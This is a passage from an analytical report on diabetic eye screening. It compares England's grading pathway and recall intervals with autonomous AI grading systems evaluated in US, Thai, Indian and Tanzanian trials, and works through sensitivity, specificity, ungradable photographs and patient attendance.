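| R2 or M1 (routine) | 3 weeks | 13 weeks, in hospital or surveillance |

From July to September 2024, only 67.0% of urgent patients (2,143 of 3,200) attended a hospital appointment within six weeks, according to *Young person and adult screening KPI data*. Some of the other 1,057 patients may have missed an appointment offered in time. Regional rates ranged from 60.7% in the East of England to 75.6% in the North East and Yorkshire. In the same quarter, screening services sent 99.1% of results letters within three weeks, so most of the delay probably came after grading.

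These patients have new, fragile vessels, and a third of them were late. The figures predate the rollout, so they can serve as a baseline for judging it but can't show whether it worked.

Freeing routine appointments is one way to get urgent patients seen sooner. Another is to reserve hospital slots for urgent screening referrals and let screening staff book them directly, as local services suggested in PHE Screening's *Survey responses will help us improve timeliness of referrals* (2019). Reserved slots would also reduce the harm false referrals do to other patients, because a queue of routine patients could no longer delay the urgent ones.

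Foot and MacEwen (2017), in *Surveillance of sight loss due to delay in ophthalmic treatment or review*, asked ophthalmologists across the UK to report patients whose sight had worsened because the health service saw or treated them late. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists summarised the result as up to 22 such patients a month. Glaucoma was the most common diagnosis, so diabetic eye disease accounts for only part of the total. Most of the harm came from late follow-up, the kind of appointment that surveillance clinics take over from hospitals. Carrie MacEwen later co-led a review of NHS eye care by Getting It Right First Time (2019), an NHS improvement programme, and the UK National Screening Committee presents the OCT rollout as in line with that review's recommendations.

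### Photographs nobody can grade

Blurred photographs also add to the demand for appointments. The screener first tries to fix the problem on the spot, for example by taking extra pictures around a cloudy patch in the lens. If the final grade is still U, the referral outcome grader decides what happens next and can exclude an eye that nobody can photograph.

*Diabetic eye screening (DES) care pathway* sends people to the slit lamp when both eyes are ungradable. The slit-lamp appointment should take place within 13 weeks of the photographs, and then every year while the photographs remain unusable. Surveillance patients whose eyes become ungradable go to hospital instead, because they are already known to have significant disease. A person with one ungradable eye and no referable disease normally comes back in 12 months.

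In the London study, 28 of every 1,000 encounters were ungradable. At that rate, the roughly 2.63 million people England screened in the year to September 2024 would have had about 74,000 ungradable results, more than the 54,893 routine hospital referrals of 2017–18. Slit-lamp examinations must be fewer, since some people need only new photographs and others have one good eye. The workload is still sizeable, and accuracy statistics often exclude this group.

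The slit-lamp part of the programme also has weak checks. When the standards changed in October 2024, the programme had no pass mark for how many slit-lamp patients attend or get an appointment on time. According to *Changes to the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme Pathway Standards*, enough data to set one was expected from late 2025. The service that inspectors visited in June 2025 was behind on both slit-lamp and routine appointments. The inspectors asked it to check whether some slit-lamp patients could go back to photographs, and to make sure that R3S patients who became ungradable were reaching hospital.

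### Two years between screenings

England also began screening some people less often to free capacity. In 2016 the UK National Screening Committee recommended screening low-risk patients every two years, and England started doing so in October 2023. Anyone aged 12 or over with two clear results in a row qualifies, according to the committee's *Diabetic eye screening changes for people at lower risk in England* (2023).

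The Ophthalmologist reports that the policy rests on an audit of nearly 350,000 patients and saves £404,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which presumably means per year of healthy life lost because of the longer interval. That is more than ten times what the NHS usually pays to gain such a year, so the money could do far more good elsewhere. According to the same article, patients with two clear results don't all face the same risk. In North East London, some Black and South Asian patients in the low-risk group were more likely to develop disease.

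*Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Broadbent, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Liverpool that randomly assigned 4,534 people to yearly screening or to an individual interval of 6, 12 or 24 months. A risk calculator set the individual interval at each visit, using the person's medical data and earlier screening results. After withdrawals, 2,097 people remained in the individual group and 2,224 in the yearly group.

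| | Individual intervals | Yearly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Attended first follow-up | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Sight-threatening disease found | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The individual group needed 43% fewer appointments, and the NHS saved about £17 per person. People told to come back in two years kept coming, although the main worry had been that they would stop.

The trial is less conclusive about missed disease. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from 11 fewer cases per 1,000 people to five more, and 11 fewer would be a large loss when yearly screening finds 17. The result was within the limit the researchers had set in advance, but the trial was too small and too short to compare how many people lost sight.

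England's national rule is cruder than the Liverpool calculator. It uses two past results but not blood sugar, blood pressure or how long someone has had diabetes. It also does not bring anyone in early, though surveillance clinics do that for people who already have more serious disease.

### When a miss is only a delay

Most misses in eye screening are really delays, because another grader will look at new photographs of the same eye. Let T be the time between screenings and m the chance that a screening misses referable disease. If the disease starts at a random moment, the patient waits T/2 on average for the next screening. Every miss adds another T. If misses are independent, then

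average time undetected = T/2 + T × m/(1 − m)

| | Misses 2% | Misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Screened every year | 6.2 months | 7.3 months |
| Screened every two years | 12.5 months | 14.7 months |

How soon screening finds disease depends much more on the interval between screenings than on the miss rate. Yearly screening that misses one case in ten finds disease sooner, on average, than two-yearly screening that misses one in fifty. Two-year recall is still reasonable because so few low-risk people develop referable disease in that time, but anyone whose disease is missed waits another two years for the next screening.

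The formula underestimates the delay for both intervals, because a grader who misses a faint lesion once may miss it again. If half of the missed cases are missed again at each later screening, a 10% miss rate adds 2.4 months to the average delay under yearly screening and 4.8 months under two-yearly screening.

People also have to come back for their next screening. In the year to September 2024, 82.3% of those offered routine screening attended, and 9.4% of eligible people had not attended for three years. A wrong all-clear may make someone less likely to return. For a patient who already has active proliferative disease, even one year may be too long to wait.

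Longer intervals also make some previously harmless errors matter. iGradingM could confuse mild retinopathy with none and do little harm, because patients with either result were recalled yearly. In England, patients with mild retinopathy are still recalled yearly, but those with two clear screenings in a row are now recalled after two years. EyeArt cleared about 16% of London patients who had mild retinopathy without maculopathy, and MONA cleared about 56%. If software like this became the first grader and its errors were independent from one screening to the next, EyeArt would clear between 2% and 3% of such patients twice in a row, and MONA about 31%. If it missed the same eyes every time, the shares would be 16% and 56%. Except for the few caught by the 10% recheck, these patients would move to two-year recall when they should be screened yearly.

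## Software that refers patients without a human grader in the United States

In England, at least two people look at a suspicious photograph before the patient gets a hospital appointment, and many patients go to a surveillance clinic instead. The United States has no national screening programme to employ graders like these. Professional guidelines recommend an eye examination every year or two, but patients mostly have to arrange it themselves. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes follow that advice, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician.

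Several companies sell software meant to close this gap. A medical assistant in a family doctor's clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result within about a minute. The first such system could either refer the patient to an eye care professional or give a negative result with the advice to "rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). No grader checks the photographs first, so every false alarm refers a patient who doesn't need it.

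### How the regulator and the maker set the targets

That first system was IDx-DR, which was also part of the Karlsburg study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells it as LumineticsCore.

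*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. IDx paid for the trial and the FDA advised on its design. The targets, set before the trial began, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software had to detect "more than mild" disease, meaning moderate retinopathy or worse, or macular oedema.

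The researchers say only that the targets reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. The formal test was easier than the targets suggest, because the trial only had to show with statistical confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The researchers used the higher target figures as the assumed performance when they calculated how many patients they needed.

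In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, the FDA treated missing retinopathy as the main risk, because treatment could come late. But it noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test may catch it, and that patients should be seeing an eye professional every year anyway to check for other conditions. The FDA considered a false referral almost harmless because the patient was already due for that yearly examination.

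Both arguments rely on patients making yearly visits, but many do not, and the software is meant to solve that problem. The second argument also leaves out the strain on eye clinics, which Britain's 95% specificity target of the 1990s was meant to limit.

The FDA has also cleared EyeArt, in 2020, and AEYE-DS, in November 2022. AEYE-DS had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022). These targets differ from those for IDx-DR, so there is no single American standard. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them with disease, a system that only just met the IDx-DR targets would miss 15 cases and make about 158 false referrals. One that only just met the AEYE-DS targets would miss 18 cases and make 117 false referrals. In its trial of 531 people, AEYE-DS did much better than its targets, with a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4%. *Autonomous AI-driven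 point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that makes AEYE-DS, describes three such trials with more than 1,200 patients in total.

### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. If the software rejected three attempts, they put in eye drops and tried up to three more times.

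A professional photographer then took wide-angle stereo photographs and an OCT scan of the same eyes. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's result. This was a demanding reference standard, because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. Partway through, the clinics began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so enough participants would have disease.

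The final analysis covered 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy. The headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that also corrects specificity for the change in recruitment. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target, though it was very probably above 75%.

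The software could grade 96.1% of the participants whom the reading centre had graded. Nearly a quarter of participants needed eye drops first, so without drops the software could presumably have graded around three-quarters.

### Photographs the software rejected

Few American primary care clinics are set up to give eye drops. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) followed seven clinics near San Francisco that took the photographs in a darkened room instead. Retina specialists at Stanford University read the photographs remotely for 18 months, and then IDx-DR read them for 12 months. The clinics used the same cameras and mostly the same staff in both periods.

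The software could not grade 446 of 1,222 sets of photographs (36.5%), and it flagged about 147 of the remaining 776. The clinics referred patients in both groups, so they sent about 49% of everyone photographed to an eye doctor, compared with about 14% when specialists read the photographs. Ungradable photographs accounted for three-quarters of the referrals in the software phase, so the reported specificity is a poor measure of the workload.

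Better training later raised the share of gradable photographs at Stanford to over 70%. More recently, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, put the software in 20 clinics over three years. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that the software could grade 72% of just over 4,000 examinations there. The positive rate was 18%. In both programmes, the gradable share is close to what the 2017 trial would probably have achieved without eye drops.

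### Eighty patients at Stanford

Dow and colleagues also compared the software's results with a specialist's in-person examination. Among the 80 patients who had both, the software caught 21 of the 22 cases (95.5% sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 35 of the 58 healthy patients (60.3% specificity) and wrongly referred the other 23.

The 80 patients in the comparison were not a random sample. They included about 30% of the flagged patients but only about 6% of the cleared ones, who had no particular reason to see a specialist. Most of the cases the software missed were therefore never discovered, which makes its sensitivity look too high. Most of the patients it correctly cleared were also left out, which makes its specificity look too low.

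Among the examined patients, 21 in 44 of those flagged had disease, as did one in 36 of those cleared. The second column below gives a rough correction by applying those shares to all 776 patients with a result, assuming the examined patients were typical of their group.

| | Examined in person | All patients with a result (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with disease | 21 | 70 |
| Flagged, without disease | 23 | 77 |
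| Cleared, with disease | 1 | 17 |
| Cleared, without disease | 35 | 612 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 80% |
| Specificity | 60.3% | 89% |

The corrected specificity is close to the trial's, so the software may have been much less prone to false alarms than 60.3% suggests. The corrected sensitivity is much less certain because it depends on a single missed patient. Chance alone could put it anywhere from under half to nearly 100%. The estimate of 17 misses may also be too high, because the cleared patients who went to a specialist may have had symptoms.

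### Seven systems in Seattle and Atlanta

The largest American comparison of algorithms used old photographs from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals and screens patients by having their photographs read remotely. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Five of the 23 companies they invited, not including IDx, took part on condition that nobody would learn which company made which algorithm.

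Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the original human grades. These figures are poor compared with the 2018 trial's, but the task was harder. The veterans' service refers patients with any retinopathy, so an algorithm had to detect even the mildest disease, as well as unreadable photographs.

In 735 patient visits that a panel of experts graded again, the service's own graders had caught every gradable case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three of the seven algorithms did significantly worse on those cases, and one found only 74.4% of the proliferative disease. Three others matched the human graders on moderate or worse disease, so a buyer's choice of product mattered a great deal.

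The results also differed between the two cities. In Atlanta, 25% to 39% of the patients an algorithm flagged were true positives, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle, but a negative result was more reliable in Atlanta. Much of this difference would have appeared even if the algorithms had worked equally well in both places. Atlanta routinely used eye drops, and 2.5% of its photographs were unreadable, compared with 16.2% in Seattle, which did not routinely use them. Because unreadable photographs counted as positives, about 30% of Seattle's cases were positive and only 15% of Atlanta's. If an algorithm had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75% in both cities, 55% of the patients it flagged in Seattle would be true positives, compared with 33% in Atlanta.

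### Do flagged patients see a specialist?

A referral helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. One group had an IDx-DR examination during their visit, while the other got a referral to an eye professional and a scripted explanation of why it mattered.

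All 81 people in the software group completed their examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The software group's high completion rate was nearly guaranteed because the examination took place at the visit where people joined the trial.

The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye professional within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but a person who has just been told they have eye disease has a much stronger reason to go than one who is due a check-up. A plainer comparison is the number of people who saw an eye professional, which was 16 in the software group and 18 in the referral group, so the workload was about the same.

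However, the two groups differed in who attended. A retina specialist read all the software group's photographs as a safety check. Measured against those readings, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 flagged patients had disease and 15 did not. If patients with and without disease were equally likely to attend, about six of the ten with disease saw an eye professional. In the referral group, none of the 18 who attended had any disease. The numbers are small, and one of the researchers was affiliated with the software's maker, but the results suggest that a system with many false alarms can still direct scarce appointments better than a general reminder can.

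Most studies without random assignment also found more testing with the software. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* cites a rise in screening from 49% to 95% after a children's service introduced it. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect among adults in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, which compared primary care clinics in the Johns Hopkins system between 2019 and 2021. Testing rose from 46.1% to 54.5% of patients at clinics that adopted the software and stayed at about 40% at the other clinics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gain was 7.6 percentage points. It was larger among Black patients, whose testing rate rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with software. Almost half the patients at those clinics still had no test, and the study did not track what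 happened to patients who tested positive.

The Stanford programme did track attendance. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) reports that 69.2% of 279 patients flagged by the software saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. The researchers could compare methods only at the university's own eye institute, where 35.5% of these patients attended, compared with 12.0% when specialists read the photographs and 11.7% when a specialist checked the software's results. The software's results arrived within 48 hours and the others took up to a week, which may explain some of the gap. But patients in the other two groups may have gone to doctors elsewhere, and the period of human reading, which began in September 2019, included the first year of the pandemic.

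*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) pools six studies and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. One of the six, the Johns Hopkins study, measured whether people had a test, not whether flagged patients went on to a specialist. In 2026, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers looked at American and Spanish studies of uptake and follow-up and could not tell whether the effects would be the same in British services.

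### Should a person check the results?

In England the software would replace a trained grader, but in many American clinics it examines patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination that year. For these patients, a system that misses one case in eight still finds seven that nobody would have looked for. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes two other advantages of LumineticsCore: it gives the result while the patient is still in the clinic, and it needs no specialist or remote reader to interpret the image.

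The speed of a result could matter more than its accuracy. Software with the sensitivity found in the 2018 trial would flag 87 of 100 patients with disease. At Stanford's attendance rates, about 31 of them would reach the eye institute if the software acted alone. With an error-free human checker whose results came later, about ten would. The real gap is probably smaller, because the attendance figures have weaknesses. Wolf and colleagues cite a randomised trial in a low-resource setting in which immediate results raised attendance by 30% compared with results after three to five days.

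Those who want a human check reply that the delay is avoidable. A clinic could tell the patient the software's result at once, book the appointment, and have someone read the photographs before then. Dow and colleagues estimated the benefit by having an experienced specialist reread the flagged photographs. Specificity rose from 60.3% to 98.2%, and the specialist dismissed none of the true cases. That last result seems too good to rely on, because Stanford's specialists, reading photographs without the software, recognised only 69.5% of the disease found by examining patients in person. If a checker recognised only that share of the true cases the software flagged, sensitivity would fall from 95.5% to about 66%.

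Supporters of autonomous software can also argue, as the FDA did, that flagged patients were due an examination anyway. If everyone followed the guidelines, even Stanford's 49% referral rate would roughly halve the number of appointments. But the same rate could lengthen the queue at an eye clinic that now sees only the patients who turn up. The company does not have to deal with that queue, but it does accept contractual liability for the software's diagnoses, which is unusual, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). This gives the maker of IDx-DR a reason to worry more about missed disease than about false referrals. Dow and colleagues suspect that the software's threshold is cautious, partly because the public may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

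The case for a human reader is much stronger for the photographs the software rejects than for those it flags. Patients whose photographs are rejected get no diagnosis on the spot, so waiting for a reader delays them little. Panels of Stanford specialists could interpret 77.7% of the rejected sets they looked at. At that rate, readers could interpret the photographs of almost 350 of the 446 patients whose sets were rejected, and most of those patients would presumably have needed no referral. Rereading the flagged photographs could spare at most 77 patients a referral, by the estimate above.

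Rechecking a sample of the patients whom the software clears, as England does with its primary graders, would not delay anyone's result. In the 2018 trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result (4.3%) had more than mild disease. The FDA's special conditions for this type of software cover matters such as testing, training and labelling, but none requires a routine recheck. A single clinic could not learn much from one, since a 10% sample at an average Massachusetts clinic would be only about 12 patients over the three years. Someone would have to pool the results of many clinics, which is the national programme's job in England.

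## Referral where specialists are scarce in Thailand and Tanzania

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and Tanzania has very few eye specialists of any kind. A referral in either country takes up an appointment that is scarcer than it would be in England or the United States, and the patient may lose a day's wages getting to it. Both countries have tried using software to tell patients immediately whether they need to see a specialist.

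### Google's system in eleven Thai clinics

The Thai health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge how severe it was. They usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist replied one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message instead and got an answer within days, occasionally within hours.

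Google built a deep-learning system that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. Its researchers worked with the ministry to install the system in 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. Over eight months, they regularly visited to observe and interview the nurses, while another study measured the system's accuracy.

Some nurses wanted to learn from the AI system's answers, and others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. The system sped up screening when it worked well, but it needed an internet connection to process each photograph, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

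The larger problem was that the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Google had trained it on high-quality pictures, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

Nurses objected most when the software rejected a picture that they believed showed no disease. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the software may not give a result when a picture has a blur or dark patch, because it might hide part of the retina. Clinicians' standards for a usable picture vary with their equipment and experience. Even if a nurse was right that no disease was visible, the software could be right to reject the picture, because disease might lie under the blur.

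Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Patients faced a journey, the loss of working time and worry about possible eye disease. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they were concerned about this hardship.

### What a rejected photograph costs

A quality cut-off is an abstention threshold, so where to set it depends on how bad it is to abstain. The earlier example of Chow's rule treated taking new photographs as half as bad as a false referral. In the Thai clinics, the patient had to travel to a specialist when the software abstained, so abstaining on a healthy person was as bad as a false referral. Google chose the cut-off to keep the software's answers accurate, apparently without taking that journey into account.

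Suppose the clinics photograph 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have disease, and the software rejects the photographs of one in five patients, whether or not they have disease. It sends 200 people to a specialist because of poor photographs, and 190 of them have no disease. Among the other 760 healthy patients, it wrongly flags about 35 if its specificity is 95.4%, the figure from the parallel accuracy study. The quality cut-off therefore causes 190 of the roughly 225 needless journeys, or about 84%.

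Lowering the cut-off would reduce the number of journeys, but the software would then give unreliable results for more blurred pictures. Each of the 200 patients has a 5% chance of disease, so clearing them all would leave ten people with undetected disease. Referring them all is also hard to justify, because at 5% a referral is barely worthwhile even if a miss is as bad as 20 false referrals. If the long journey makes a false referral twice as harmful, referral is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 9%.

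The researchers instead had eye specialists review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records and then decide whether the patient needed to travel, much as England's referral outcome graders do. If Thai specialists could interpret the same share of rejected photographs as Stanford's did (77.7%), only about 45 of the 200 patients would have to travel because of a poor photograph, plus any in whom the specialists saw disease.

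This uses the same cut-off but makes abstaining much less of a burden on the patient. The programme still needs specialists to read a fifth of the photographs, and the patients in that fifth don't get an immediate answer. Google's team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect pictures. Better lighting might cost less than either, and it would also help the specialists.

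### Accuracy in the Thai national programme

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study, which included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave each patient a result in real time, and regional retina specialists read every photograph as a safety check. Other retina specialists supplied the reference standard. The table gives the results for sight-threatening retinopathy.

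| | Software | Specialists doing the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of flagged patients who had the disease | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software missed about nine in every 100 cases and the specialists about 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Readers who miss more cases than the software can still make screening safer if they add referrals and don't cancel any. If the programme refers everyone whom either the software or the specialist flags, and their errors are independent, sensitivity rises to 98.7% and specificity falls to 91.1%. If it refers only patients whom both flag, sensitivity drops to 77.5%, worse than either achieves alone. The software and the specialists probably struggle with some of the same photographs, so the real changes would be smaller under either rule. Scotland's programme can only use the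 second rule, because its graders never see the patients whom the software clears.

The study left out people with known severe retinopathy and people whose eyes could not be photographed. The second exclusion may make the system look better than it is, since almost half of such patients in Karlsburg had referable disease.

The Thai sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable photographs or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% screening target and referred people at the same rate, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year, or 4,250 for each retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could see many of these patients, but the queue would still be very long, even with software this accurate.

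Researchers in Thailand have also tried screening patients in order of risk. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* describes a study of patients with mild or no retinopathy at four centres. A model used their photographs to predict who was most likely to develop moderate or worse disease, and the centres scheduled the next round of screening in that order. This could bring the highest-risk patients in sooner without adding appointments.

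### An audit after deployment in India

Google's automated retinal disease assessment system (ARDA) screened its first patient at a clinic in Madurai, India, and had screened more than 200,000 worldwide by the time Google published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Studies before deployment cannot guarantee that software will keep working as cameras, staff and patients change. Brant, Yin and colleagues therefore audited ARDA in routine use at Aravind Eye Hospital, using about 1% of the retinal photographs (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025).

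A 1% sample can measure a large programme well. If a programme screens 200,000 people and 5% have referable disease, the sample contains 2,000 people, about 100 of them with the disease. If the software found 95 of those 100, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 89% and 98%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious fault, but such an audit, like England's 10% recheck, finds few of the people whose disease the software missed.

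The same sampling rate is nearly useless for checking a single clinic. A clinic that screens 2,000 people a year would contribute 20 patients to the audit, perhaps one of them with referable disease. A dirty camera or poor lighting there could go unnoticed in the national figures for years. A programme could instead sample a larger share of patients from small or new clinics, or track how many photographs the software rejects at each clinic. Rejection rates, which exposed the most serious problem in Thailand, need no expert grading.

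### The Tanzanian trial

For a decade until 2020, a mobile team photographed patients at diabetes clinics in Tanzania's Kilimanjaro region and took the pictures back to the referral hospital. A trainee eye doctor graded them, usually a few weeks later, and staff sent the results by text or phone. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, report that only 42% of the people the programme referred went to the hospital. Tanzania has no widely available postal service, and many older and poorer people have little or no access to a phone. In 300 interviews with patients, the researchers found that people were more likely to attend if they knew where the hospital was and that treatment was possible.

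Cleland and colleagues designed a randomised trial to test whether an immediate result would help. They chose SELENA+, the system developed in Singapore, because it was the only one they found that had regulatory approval, worked offline and with different cameras, and had evidence from an African population. In an earlier study in Zambia, it had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0%.

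Everyone in the trial had eye drops and two photographs of each eye. In the software group, a member of the screening team gave patients their result straight away, then explained the disease, the referral and the available treatments. Patients in the other group got the same explanation by telephone, typically two to four weeks later, after a trainee eye doctor had graded their photographs.

Graders from the English screening programme decided who had referable disease, a category that here included ungradable photographs. The main measure was the share of these people who reached the specialist clinic within eight weeks. A patient whom the software wrongly cleared therefore counted as a failure, as did one who was referred but didn't go.

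The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results in October 2026, in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*.

| | Software and immediate advice | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| People with referable disease who attended within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Average time from screening to attendance, among those who attended | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

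The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* suggests that the immediate result and face-to-face advice may explain part of the difference. That seems plausible, especially where a telephone call may never reach the patient. But the trial changed the timing, how staff gave advice and the grader together, so it cannot separate their effects. Human graders in the clinic might have done as much good as the software, if Tanzania had enough of them.

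A smaller trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. The researchers screened 827 people and randomised the 275 whom the software flagged, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Of those told the software's result immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those advised later, after human grading. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the true gain could be much smaller.

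The eight-week limit may exaggerate the Tanzanian benefit slightly. It ran from the day of screening, so a patient who waited four weeks for a telephone call had only four weeks left to attend. Some people in the standard group may have arrived after the deadline. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks partly to reduce this bias, and thought that later visits would be less and less related to the screening result.

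Even with an immediate result, about two in three people with referable disease did not reach the clinic in time. The 42% from the earlier programme is not directly comparable with these figures, because it left out everyone whose disease the graders had missed. The trial was too small to establish whether more patients received treatment or kept their sight.

### Four systems on the same Kilimanjaro photographs

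The same research group compared SELENA+ with three competitors on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro screening programme. English-trained graders again supplied the reference standard and found referable disease in 379 people. The percentages below come from the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), and the counts are calculated from them.

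| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed, of 379 | False referrals, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI (Remidio) | 93.7% | 70.3% | 24 | 92 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 31 | 84 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 40 | 72 |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61 | 65 |

The four systems' results resemble those of one product set at four thresholds, with the systems that find more cases also making more false referrals. Remidio's system finds 37 more cases than OphtAI and makes 27 more false referrals, fewer than one for each extra case. That ratio is much lower than Karlsburg's, but it depends on 55% of these people having referable disease. If only 5% had it, Remidio's system would make about 17 more false referrals than OphtAI for each extra case it found.

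Many of the misses involved photographs that the human graders could not assess. Without those photographs, the four systems' sensitivities rise to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Three systems found all 93 people with proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one.

OphtAI had the lowest sensitivity here, but in the London comparison it had a higher sensitivity than MONA or Remidio. Both rankings could be correct, because the two studies treated ungradable photographs differently and may have used different software versions and settings. A health service in Tanzania would be unwise to choose a system based on the London results. The researchers did not design the study to identify the best system. They found 26 systems, but only four met their criteria and had makers willing to let them publish the results openly.

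For a clinic with an internet connection like those in Thailand, the ability to work offline could matter more in choosing a system than a few points of sensitivity. Remidio's system works offline as standard, and SELENA+ can also do so. The makers of MONA and OphtAI said only that they could potentially offer offline use.

### Multiplying sensitivity by attendance

A patient with disease reaches care only if the screening test flags them and they then go to the clinic. Let S be the test's sensitivity and A the share of correctly flagged patients who attend. Then

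share of cases that reach care = S × A

The trial's 35.9% is already sensitivity multiplied by attendance, because it is a share of everyone with referable disease. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 91.8% on the Kilimanjaro photographs. If it did equally well in the trial, about 39% of the patients it correctly flagged went to the clinic, and a perfect test with the same attendance would have raised the share reaching care only from 35.9% to about 39%. If the trainee doctors' grading was about as sensitive, attendance in the standard group was about 20%.

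The next table applies these two attendance rates to 1,000 people. It assumes that 225 of them have referable disease, the same proportion Cleland and colleagues assumed when planning the trial, and that flagged patients without disease attend as often as those with it. OphtAI's accuracy in Kilimanjaro stands in for a higher threshold and Remidio's for a lower one.

| | Attend with disease | Attend without disease |
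|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, delayed result | 38 | 33 |
| Lower threshold, delayed result | 42 | 46 |
| Higher threshold, immediate result | 74 | 63 |
| Lower threshold, immediate result | 82 | 90 |

Compared with the top row, lowering the threshold brings four more people with disease to the clinic and 13 more without it. Giving immediate results at the original threshold brings 36 more people with disease and about 30 more without it. Immediate results therefore help more patients, with fewer unnecessary appointments for each additional case.

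Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so lowering the threshold can multiply the number of patients reaching care by at most 1/S, where S is the current sensitivity. For OphtAI that is 1.19, an increase of 19%. Anything that raises attendance by a larger proportion gets more patients to care than any threshold could. Giving patients their results immediately raised attendance by 30% in Rwanda and roughly doubled it in Tanzania.

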